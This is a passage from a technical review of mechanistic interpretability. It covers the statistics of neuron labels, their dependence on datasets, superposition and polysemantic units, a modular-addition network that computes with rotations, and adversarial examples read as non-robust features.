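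Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far such a choice can go wrong. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits a concept, and labelling searches for a concept that fits part of a network, so the same theory of error applies. If there are |*C*| candidate labels and *n* independent test inputs, then with probability 1 − δ every measured accuracy lies within

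*r* = √( ln(2|*C*| / δ) / 2*n* )

of its true value. The chosen label is then at most 2*r* worse than the best one available. For IoU, *n* counts only the inputs where the unit is active or the concept is present, which can be very few for a rare concept. With 100 such inputs and δ = 0.05, *r* is 0.14 for a single candidate and 0.23 for 1,197.

These are worst-case margins, and typical errors are smaller. Network Dissection also counts pixels, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so its very large *n* overstates the number of independent examples. Adding candidates increases *r* slowly, with the square root of a logarithm. A shortage of examples increases it more, and some Broden concepts have only about ten images.

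Correcting for the number of comparisons can rule out labels that look excellent. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) searches TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for units that track diagnostic codes in emergency-department records. For each of four prediction tasks, it selects the unit–concept pair with the best combination of strength and exclusivity. After correction, two of the four pairs were significant, and the other two had p-values of 0.89 and 1.00. The unit in the pair with the p-value of 1.00 had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 units. That ranking means little by itself, because some unit has to rank first for every concept.

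In a more extreme case, the network had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT language model with random weights. Many combinations of the model's units had statistically significant correlations with whether a film review was positive or negative.

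Correction removes those correlations, but it doesn't help with a second result. A layer probe trained on the same random network predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing, presumably because random weights still pass on some information about the words. A score can therefore be far above chance without being evidence of anything the network has learned. A better baseline than chance is the score from the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights.

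### Labels that change with the dataset

None of these corrections helps if the test inputs are unusual. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines the sentences that most activate individual units in BERT's final layer. For unit 221, each of three text collections suggested a clear label, but the three labels had nothing in common. The top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

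The team examined 25 randomly chosen units with four text collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences, without knowing which sets held the ten sentences that activated a unit most and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets and 14% of the random ones. The average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random mixtures of units showed patterns just as often as single units, at 82%. That may partly reflect the choice of layer, since BERT's layer outputs don't pass through an activation function that would set single units apart.

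Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two causes. Each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences, and a simple classifier could usually tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble one another, whatever the direction means. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some found patterns far more readily than others.

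The units still had some meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or steadily less frequent in all four collections as the unit's activation rose, far more than chance would produce. But in any one collection, the share was between 23% and 30%, so most trends found in one collection did not hold in all four.

The problem also affects image networks. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same 18-layer ResNet, using two of the image collections that make up Broden. Of the 123 units labelled both times, about half got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. Some of the other changes were harmless,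 such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".

One possible explanation is that such units respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both. But a unit could respond to both pool tables and horses and still fail this check, because a unit with a fixed active area can't score well on a very rare concept, and a concept can be much rarer in one image collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

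*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the same kind of dependence in Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model. The researchers looked for units that predict when the model will make up an answer. On three sets of questions, their procedure picked 10, 8 and 4 units out of 348,160. One pair of question sets had 4 selected units in common, another had 1, and the third had none, so no unit was selected for all three. Nineteen of the 22 selections correlated strongly with units that the procedure had passed over, so its choice of units was partly arbitrary.

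An overlap of four is still far more than chance would give, and a classifier trained on one set of questions predicted errors on the others better than guessing. The sets do seem to share a signal, but other units carry it too. The label "hallucination" is also doubtful, because the study compared questions the model answered correctly ten times out of ten with questions it never got right, and counted refusals as wrong answers. A unit that only tracked unfamiliar questions would score just as well.

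Some labels are more fragile than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units that promote one specific next word should behave more consistently, since the texts that activate them most come from at least two different sources. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many learned features become less active on a different body of text, but that those still active are about as easy to interpret there. That finding concerns how well labels score on each body of text, and a feature could score well on both with a different label for each.

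### What a sound scoring protocol includes

Avoiding wrong labels depends largely on choosing the test inputs well. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a search for a "politician" unit. If the inputs are only names of politicians and of other people, the test can't distinguish that unit from one that responds to anything political, such as the name of a party. If they are only names of politicians and random words, the test can't rule out a unit that responds to people in general. A good dataset therefore includes both the names of other people and political terms that don't name a politician.

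The remaining steps follow from the failures above:

1. Find the label on one set of inputs and score it on another.
2. Report precision and recall together, along with the activation threshold and how common the concept is, and add a score that passes both label tests.
3. Draw inputs from the unit's whole range of activation. If the sample contains extra top inputs, weight them back down to their true share before calculating the score.
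4. Count every unit and label compared, including the discarded ones, and correct for that number.
5. Run the same search on random mixtures of units and on a copy of the network with random weights. In AlexNet, a randomly rotated layer still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original.
6. Resample the inputs and label the unit again. Yan and colleagues do this 100 times and report the smallest group of labels that covers at least 95 of the runs, which is more honest than a single name when several are close.
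7. Repeat the search on a dataset from a different source, because resampling one collection can't reveal what that collection leaves out.
8. When the claim is that particular units carry a concept, check whether other units would have done as well. Cavus and colleagues suggest treating the claim with caution if more than about 30% of the chosen units have a correlation above 0.7 with a unit outside the group.

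## One unit for several concepts, and one concept over several units

Careful scoring can show that a label is wrong, but it can't find a correct one for a unit that no single concept fits. Such units appear whenever a layer stores concepts as combinations of units, which can be shown with an example of only four units.

### Four units, six concepts

Suppose a layer has four units that are either on or off, and each of six concepts switches on a different pair of them. For now, every input shows exactly one concept, and all six are equally common.

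| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| piano | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fern | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can identify every concept without error. For example, it can detect dogs by adding the activations of units 1 and 2 and applying a threshold of 1.5 to the total. The total is 2 for a dog, 0 for a fern, and 1 for each of the other four concepts, which share one unit with "dog".

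No unit has a good label, though. Unit 1 is on for dogs, wheels and lamps, so the label "dog" has perfect recall but a precision of only 1/3. Its IoU, computed over whole inputs, is also 1/3. The labels "wheel" and "lamp" get the same scores, and the other units follow the same pattern. Better data wouldn't help, because these scores contain no measurement error.

Ablation leads to the same conclusion. With unit 1 fixed at zero, the network misses every dog, wheel and lamp but still recognises the other three concepts. Units 1 and 2 meet Freiesleben's two conditions for representing "dog" only as a pair.

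With *n* units there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each unit belongs to *n* − 1 of them. The best label for any unit has a precision and an IoU of 1/(*n* − 1). At 26 units the IoU is exactly 0.04, and a label must exceed that value to pass Network Dissection's cut-off. At that size or larger, the procedure would label no units, although the next layer could still read every concept perfectly. A layer of 256 units could hold 32,640 concepts this way, and the best label for a unit would have a precision of 0.4%.

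The labels get worse because the number of concepts grows faster than the number of units. Width alone wouldn't have this effect, since six units could represent six concepts with one unit each. Whether trained networks also gain concepts faster than units as they widen is an empirical question.

The code becomes ambiguous when two concepts appear together. A dog and a fern switch on all four units, but so do a wheel and a piano, or a lamp and snow. A dog and a wheel switch on units 1, 2 and 3, and so do two other pairs. The 15 possible pairs of concepts produce only five patterns of activity, each shared by three pairs. If activations could add up, so that unit 1 reached 2 for a dog with a wheel, 12 of the 15 pairs would become distinguishable. The three pairs that switch on all four units would still produce identical patterns.

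The code therefore works well only if concepts rarely appear together. If each of the six concepts appears independently in 1% of inputs, about 0.15% of inputs contain two or more and are ambiguous, compared with 34% if each appears in 20% of inputs.

### Superposition

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to Nguyen and colleagues (2016), who described "multifaceted" neurons. Olah and colleagues (2017) popularised it with the example of a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists call a similar idea mixed selectivity. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation affects the network's behaviour for both concepts.

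The best-known explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature's direction is the set of activations it produces, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" in the pair code. The direction for "wheel", (1, 0, 1, 0), overlaps with it at unit 1, so a wheel adds 1 to the total that the next layer uses to detect dogs. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and the threshold of 1.5 filters it out.

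*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can find codes of this kind without anyone designing them. The paper trained small networks to squeeze a list of made-up features *x* into a shorter list of hidden numbers *h* and then reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a matrix of weights whose column *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors, each weighted by the feature's importance *I*ᵢ.

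A network with two hidden units stores more of five features when each feature is present less often. When all five are always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has hidden numbers. For that version, the quantity that training minimises is roughly

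Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the error from interference, and it grows with any overlap between directions, positive or negative. A ReLU removes the error from negative overlap when only one feature is present, because it sets the resulting negative outputs to zero. Negative constants in *b* also remove the error from small positive overlaps. The remaining error comes mainly from features that appear together, which sparsity makes rare.

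*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features are each present independently with probability *p*, and the network has one hidden number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. One output is ReLU(*h*) and the other is ReLU(−*h*). Both are correct unless the two features appear together and cancel out, so the total expected error is 2*p*². A network that instead reserves *h* for the first feature and always answers "absent" for the second has an expected error of *p*. Sharing *h* is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 1% it reduces the error fifty-fold. If the alternative network answers with the second feature's average value instead of "absent", sharing is better when *p* is below one third.

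In this example, no linear readout of *h* can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, although the ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. A mediocre score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity of the features and the importance of the second feature relative to the first. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it together with the first, or stored it in place of the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and matched a calculation of which option has the lowest error.

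A wide layer can hold a very large number of features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reading those features is harder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of *k* simultaneously present features needs a width that grows almost as fast as *k*². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a width proportional to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

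### Other causes of polysemantic units

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear" how far these results generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of these methods doesn't prove that superposition occurs.

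Polysemantic units don't prove that a layer uses superposition either. Rotating a layer's activations, as in the AlexNet test, makes each unit respond to a mixture of features. But Shi and colleagues point out that features stored in perpendicular directions stay perpendicular, so there is still no superposition. A unit can therefore be polysemantic even when the layer has enough dimensions for all its features.

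Chance can also produce polysemantic units. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues cite, showed that this can happen even when there are enough units for all the features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes it to the random starting weights, which can place a unit close to several concepts. By a rough calculation, if each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 units at random, about five pairs of features would share a unit, even though nine-tenths of the units would remain unused.

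Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, studied polysemantic units in a network that they say rules out superposition by design. Its last hidden layer has far fewer units than there are classes, and each class is linked to at most five of these units, with equal weight. They trained a version with 50 units in that layer on a mix of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Many units served both birds and cars, which have little in common apart from colour. When they grouped the images that activated each unit by the network's activations in earlier layers, the groups separated birds from cars perfectly. They found an average of 2.6 concepts per unit, and 4.9 in a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

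Whether this design excludes superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each class is a feature, the network stores 396 features in 50 units and identifies each by its combination of five units, much like the pair code. The experiment does show that units can become polysemantic because the output layer forces many classes to share them. With 1,000 classes, five links per class and 50 units, each unit serves 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that a person couldn't name one concept common to all of those classes either.

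In language models, some units may only look polysemantic. A unit that is active for both river banks and savings banks could be responding to one simple property, the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that earlier work on polysemantic units didn't check whether the inputs that activated a unit for different "concepts" shared a word form.

A high overlap between classes is also hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* selected the 30% of units in GPT-2 with the highest activations for positive film reviews and did the same for negative ones. The two selections shared more than 60% of their units, which the paper takes as a high degree of polysemanticity. That is well above the overlap of about 30% expected by chance, but both sets of texts are English film reviews, so a unit that tracks talk of films or actors would be selected for both even if it tracked nothing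 else.

### Longer labels

Every unit in the pair code has a label that fits it exactly. For example, "dog OR wheel OR lamp" matches unit 1 with an IoU of 1. Several methods keep the unit and extend its label in this way.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that fit the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes. Their search starts from the single concepts with the highest IoU. At each step it extends the ten best formulas with another concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best results. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Unit 106 had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except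 football fields.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas by hand.

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example (shortened formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (all have vertical rails) |
| A narrower version of a named concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
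| At least some unrelated things | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

They count only the last group, 31% of the sample, as polysemantic. Someone who read only the formulas would probably add the 28 units in the second row and get 53%. But each of those units responds to one visual property that the dataset has no label for. Some of the 40 units in the last group may do so too, if the inspectors overlooked what the images had in common.

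A longer formula can also score well without explaining anything. Mu and Andreas applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The formula for unit 473 had an IoU of 0.586, far higher than any of their image examples. It is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". They classify this unit as "unclear". Most sentence pairs meet these conditions, so the high score probably reflects little more than how often the unit is on. In this network, scores were still rising with formulas of more than 30 terms.

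A formula that lists every input that activates a unit has a perfect IoU but is just a copy of the data. Another term is worth adding if it raises the score on inputs the search hasn't used, by more than the same search would gain on a random mixture of units. The comparison with random mixtures matters more for formulas than for single labels because the search has so many candidates. The 1,105 concepts in this study can form 609,960 pairs with OR alone.

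Even an exact formula can be of little use. When unit 1 of the pair code is on, "dog OR wheel OR lamp" leaves three possibilities, and only the other units show which one is present. With 256 units, the exact label for a single unit would list 255 concepts. Labeling the pair "units 1 and 2" as "dog" would be more informative.

Oikarinen and Weng replace the logical formula with a weighted sum, so that a label can also describe how strongly a unit responds. For an image *x*, the predicted activation is

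*s*(*x*) = *w*₁P(*c*₁|*x*) + *w*₂P(*c*₂|*x*) + …

where P(*c*|*x*) is the probability that concept *c* is present. These probabilities come from human annotations or from a model trained to match images with text. A regression that favours small numbers of concepts selects candidates, and a second search adds them one by one. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another one hardly improves the prediction. The unit that responds strongly to skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals can thus have both concepts in its label, with different weights. Another unit in the same layer responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so a label with several terms doesn't have to mean several unrelated roles.

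To test a label, Oikarinen and Weng replace the unit's real activation with the one the label predicts and measure how much the network's loss changes on each image. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the unit's average activation scores 0. Weighted sums of concepts scored more than three times as high as labels from earlier methods. Those earlier labels had only one concept each, so part of the gain presumably comes just from using longer labels.

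*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a unit in a language model several separate explanations. A language model first describes the texts that activate the unit most, and a second prompt splits these descriptions into simple conditions. The system groups conditions with similar wording and picks one from each group as an explanation. It then rewrites each explanation up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the unit's activation on new text. In three open models, the 200 most frequently active units in each layer had between 2.2 and 5.5 explanations on average.

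Rewriting the explanations raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The main comparison is with the same system without the rewriting step, which produces the same number of explanations. The gain therefore shows that feedback improves the wording, but it doesn't show that several explanations are better than one.

The number of explanations is also a poor measure of how many unrelated concepts a unit responds to. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B has three explanations: the town name "Rolla", names of towns linked to notable institutions, and names of towns anywhere in the world, which include the other two. An older method described this unit only as responding to names of particular US cities, often near a mention of a university. Because the system groups sentences about the unit rather than the texts that activate it, a more verbose language model could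 raise the count without any change in the unit.

### Measuring polysemanticity against chance

A count that doesn't depend on an inspector's eye or a language model's phrasing needs a baseline. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score that compares each unit with scrambled data. They computed it for two late stages of a 50-layer ResNet, with higher scores in the deeper one. The procedure for one unit is:

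1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the unit most. Convert each into a list of 512 numbers with CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same way so that they can be compared.
2. Sort the patches into two to five groups and measure how well separated the groups are. This is *S*, the average silhouette.
3. Measure how closely the groups match the class labels of the photographs. This is *Q*, the normalised mutual information.
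4. For each group, find the two phrases closest to its average and take the difference in similarity between them. The mean of these differences is *D*, which is meant to show how clearly the groups can be named.
5. Calculate each score 20 more times on scrambled data. Express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the scrambled average, and convert this to a scale from 0 to 1 on which 0.5 means chance.
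6. Multiply the three results.

The index is the product of the three scores, so a unit needs clear groups, a match with the classes and distinct names to score highly. A unit at chance level on all three has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125.

The baseline for *S* doesn't work as described. It applies random rotations to the patches' lists of numbers, but the silhouette depends only on the distances between patches, which rotation doesn't change. The "scrambled" patches therefore form the same groups as the real ones. Yet the paper reports that *S* alone perfectly separates real units from scrambled ones, which couldn't happen with the baseline as described. Shuffling each of the 512 numbers separately across the patches would be a better test, because it would break up any groups.

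A different problem with *D* is that the two closest phrases may well be the same name in different templates, because the 1,602 phrases are 267 names, each in six sentence templates. *D* also doesn't compare the groups with each other, so a unit for dogs whose patches split neatly into two breeds could score well on all three parts, although few people would call it polysemantic.

The reported results aren't very consistent either. For the deeper stage, the text gives 0.599 as the probability that a real unit outscores a scrambled one, but the table gives 0.987. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the correlation between the two rankings of units was only 0.42. With a different text model, the values of *D* correlated with the originals at 0.21. They mention this dependence on the text model as a limitation.

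They also tested ten high-scoring units by editing images. In each image, they replaced the patch that activated the unit most:

- A patch from the same group raised the activation, by 0.15 on average relative to the unit's typical range.
- A patch from the unit's other group lowered it.
- A patch from an unrelated unit also lowered it.
- A same-group patch pasted elsewhere in the image left the activation at the original position almost unchanged.

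Gupta and Kumar read this as causal evidence for the groups. The second result fits this reading poorly, because patches from the other group are also among the 50 that activate the unit most. A unit that responds to both groups should have stayed about as active. Perhaps the pasted patches clashed with their surroundings, or the unit depends on more of the image than the patch. The test also measures only the unit's activation, while Barez and colleagues' definition requires checking whether the network's output changes.

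Norrenbrock and colleagues test, without naming any concepts, whether splitting a unit into its separate concepts makes the network's answers more useful. Their networks output a list of possible classes that is long enough to contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. On ImageNet, with an 88% guarantee, splitting the units cut the average list to 66% of its former length. Part of this gain may come from the method's procedure, which uses the network's highest-ranked classes to decide which of a unit's concepts is present, then withdraws the unit's support from classes that don't share that concept. Comparing these results with random splits of the same units would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right concepts.

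## Units that track something people have no word for

A label with several terms still assumes that people have a word for each one. That assumption can fail in three ways:

- The concept has an ordinary name, but the labelled probe dataset leaves it out.
- Nobody has named the concept yet, but someone could do so after studying the network.
- The concept may have no description short enough for people to use.

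A low matching score looks the same in all three situations, although they call for different responses.

A gap in the dataset is the easiest problem to fix, because an annotator could add the missing label, such as the "vertical rails" label that Mu and Andreas's dataset lacked. Räz compares this problem with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false, because the set may not contain the true one. People who look at the active regions aren't limited to a fixed set of labels, but one region fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Pictures of shiny tubes that aren't planes could help show which description fits.

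Researchers named the unit for sums below four in Rumelhart and colleagues' adding network only after studying it. The same happened on a larger scale with a later network that also does addition.

### A network that adds by rotating

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7, because the count returns to 0 at 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this sum. Its main layer had 512 hidden units. It received two numbers from 0 to 112, each represented by one active input out of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

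These units don't fit the labels people would probably try, such as "even", "small" or "multiple of three". A simplified unit shows why. Its activation depends only on the first number, *a*, and equals cos(2π × 42*a*/113). If the unit counts as active when this value is positive, then among the numbers from 0 to 19 it is active for 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16 and 19.

| Label | Numbers that fit the label | Of these, numbers that activate the unit | Recall |
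|---|---|---|---|
| even | 57 | 29 | 51% |
| 56 or less | 57 | 29 | 51% |
| multiple of three | 38 | 20 | 53% |
| any number | 113 | 57 | 50% |

One short rule describes the unit exactly. If the numbers are placed around a circle, starting at the top and moving 42/113 of a full turn from each number to the next, the unit is active for those that land in the top half. Knowing that a number is even, by contrast, barely helps predict whether it activates the unit.

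Nanda and colleagues found that the whole network works with circles of this kind:

1. The input weights turn each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network relies on five values of *k*, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle of the network combines the two numbers using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). This amounts to turning by *a* and then by *b*.
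3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) at every key frequency and add up the results. All five cosines reach their maximum together only when *c* is the right answer.

The network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

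The hidden units fit this account well. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the formulas' values, the network's loss (the error that training minimises) rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The network therefore uses these frequencies to produce its answers.

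This is a favourable case because the network is tiny and has a single task with well-understood mathematics, and the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Another 79 units don't fit a single frequency as well. The result can't show that unlabelled units in large networks are similarly regular, but it does show that a failed label isn't evidence of disorder, since every label in the table above fails for a unit with a perfectly regular response.

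Researchers who already think in frequencies can make the same kind of mistake. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), that impression came from using a frequency analysis suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on the 113-hour dial, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 on the dial. In an analysis based on exponents, only a few frequencies remain and the units fall into clean groups. Before anyone tried this, the units seemed to have no compact description, so any claim that a network's units lack one is provisional.

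### Image patterns that people don't use

The best-known evidence for concepts that people may have no word for comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes alter patterns that help predict the right class.

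*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, and treats the activations in a classifier's last hidden layer as the features it uses. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each image. For example, if sweaters are labelled +1 and shoes −1, a faint texture that gives +0.1 for sweaters and −0.1 for shoes is a useful feature, but it isn't robust if an invisible change to the image can shift its value by 0.2.

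To test whether such fragile features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

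The new class was random in one version and set by a fixed rule in the other, under which every dog might be labeled "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Slightly changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
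| Slightly changed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The new networks had evidently learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on such features.

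That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which measured the accuracy of whole networks and did not identify a hidden unit that tracks one of these patterns. People might also be able to describe a pattern they don't use. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which people may ignore because other cues are easier to see from a distance. Someone could study that texture and name it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers the less hopeful possibility that people can't grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image.

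### What the later disputes changed

The basic result has held up. Several groups published commentaries on it in the online journal *Distill*, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. In one commentary, Gabriel Goh showed that in the version with random labels, some visible information about the new class leaks into the images. This accounts for only a small part of the accuracy, and it can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible content matches the wrong class. In another, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify, which shows that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features.

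In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the patterns are. They made one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. One used class labels, and the other three trained networks without labels to fill in hidden parts of an image, remove noise, or give altered copies of an image similar activations (contrastive learning). A layer probe then measured how well each network's activations predicted the class, relative to training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four relative scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with class labels but only 0.074 with contrastive learning.

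Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training, which is a good reason to doubt that these features are general properties of objects, as "wheel" or "fur" might be. This matters less for labelling, because a classifier trained with class labels does use these patterns. An accurate description of its units would have to include them even if no other network used them.

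*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation that could let people describe the patterns in ordinary words. When features have overlapping directions, an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to "cat". The combined change looks like noise because the 100 features have nothing else in common, but each of them could have a name. On this account, the new networks learned combinations of useful features from the relabelled images, rather than a single concept that people have no word for.

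Their best evidence comes from small artificial networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. For real images, they compared versions of an 18-layer ResNet that differed in resistance to attack. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned list. The rewriting was more accurate for more resistant networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rewrite, whether or not the features overlap.

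The two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained the same kind of artificial network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust patterns. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Keeping fewer features reduced superposition. The set-up made this outcome likely, though, because the strong features were 30 times larger and the permitted changes were typically several times larger than any value a weak feature could take. Nobody has yet shown the same link in a network trained on photographs.

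### Do networks end up with human concepts?

One view is that networks do learn many of the same concepts as people, because some concepts fit the world better than others and any good learner will find them. Barez and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks trained separately on similar tasks tend towards similar internal representations. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, yet McGrath and colleagues (2021), whom Nanda and colleagues cite, found that it quickly acquired many human chess concepts and reinvented human opening theory.

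The general evidence for convergence is weaker. Barez and colleagues distinguish convergence on the same algorithms, which has reasonable support, from convergence on the same representations, which has less. Studies of shared representations usually rely on numerical measures of similarity, and work from 2026 found their results fragile. Even modular addition, like exclusive-or, has more than one solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks share an abstract algorithm, but also describes earlier findings that simple one-layer networks use every available frequency while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

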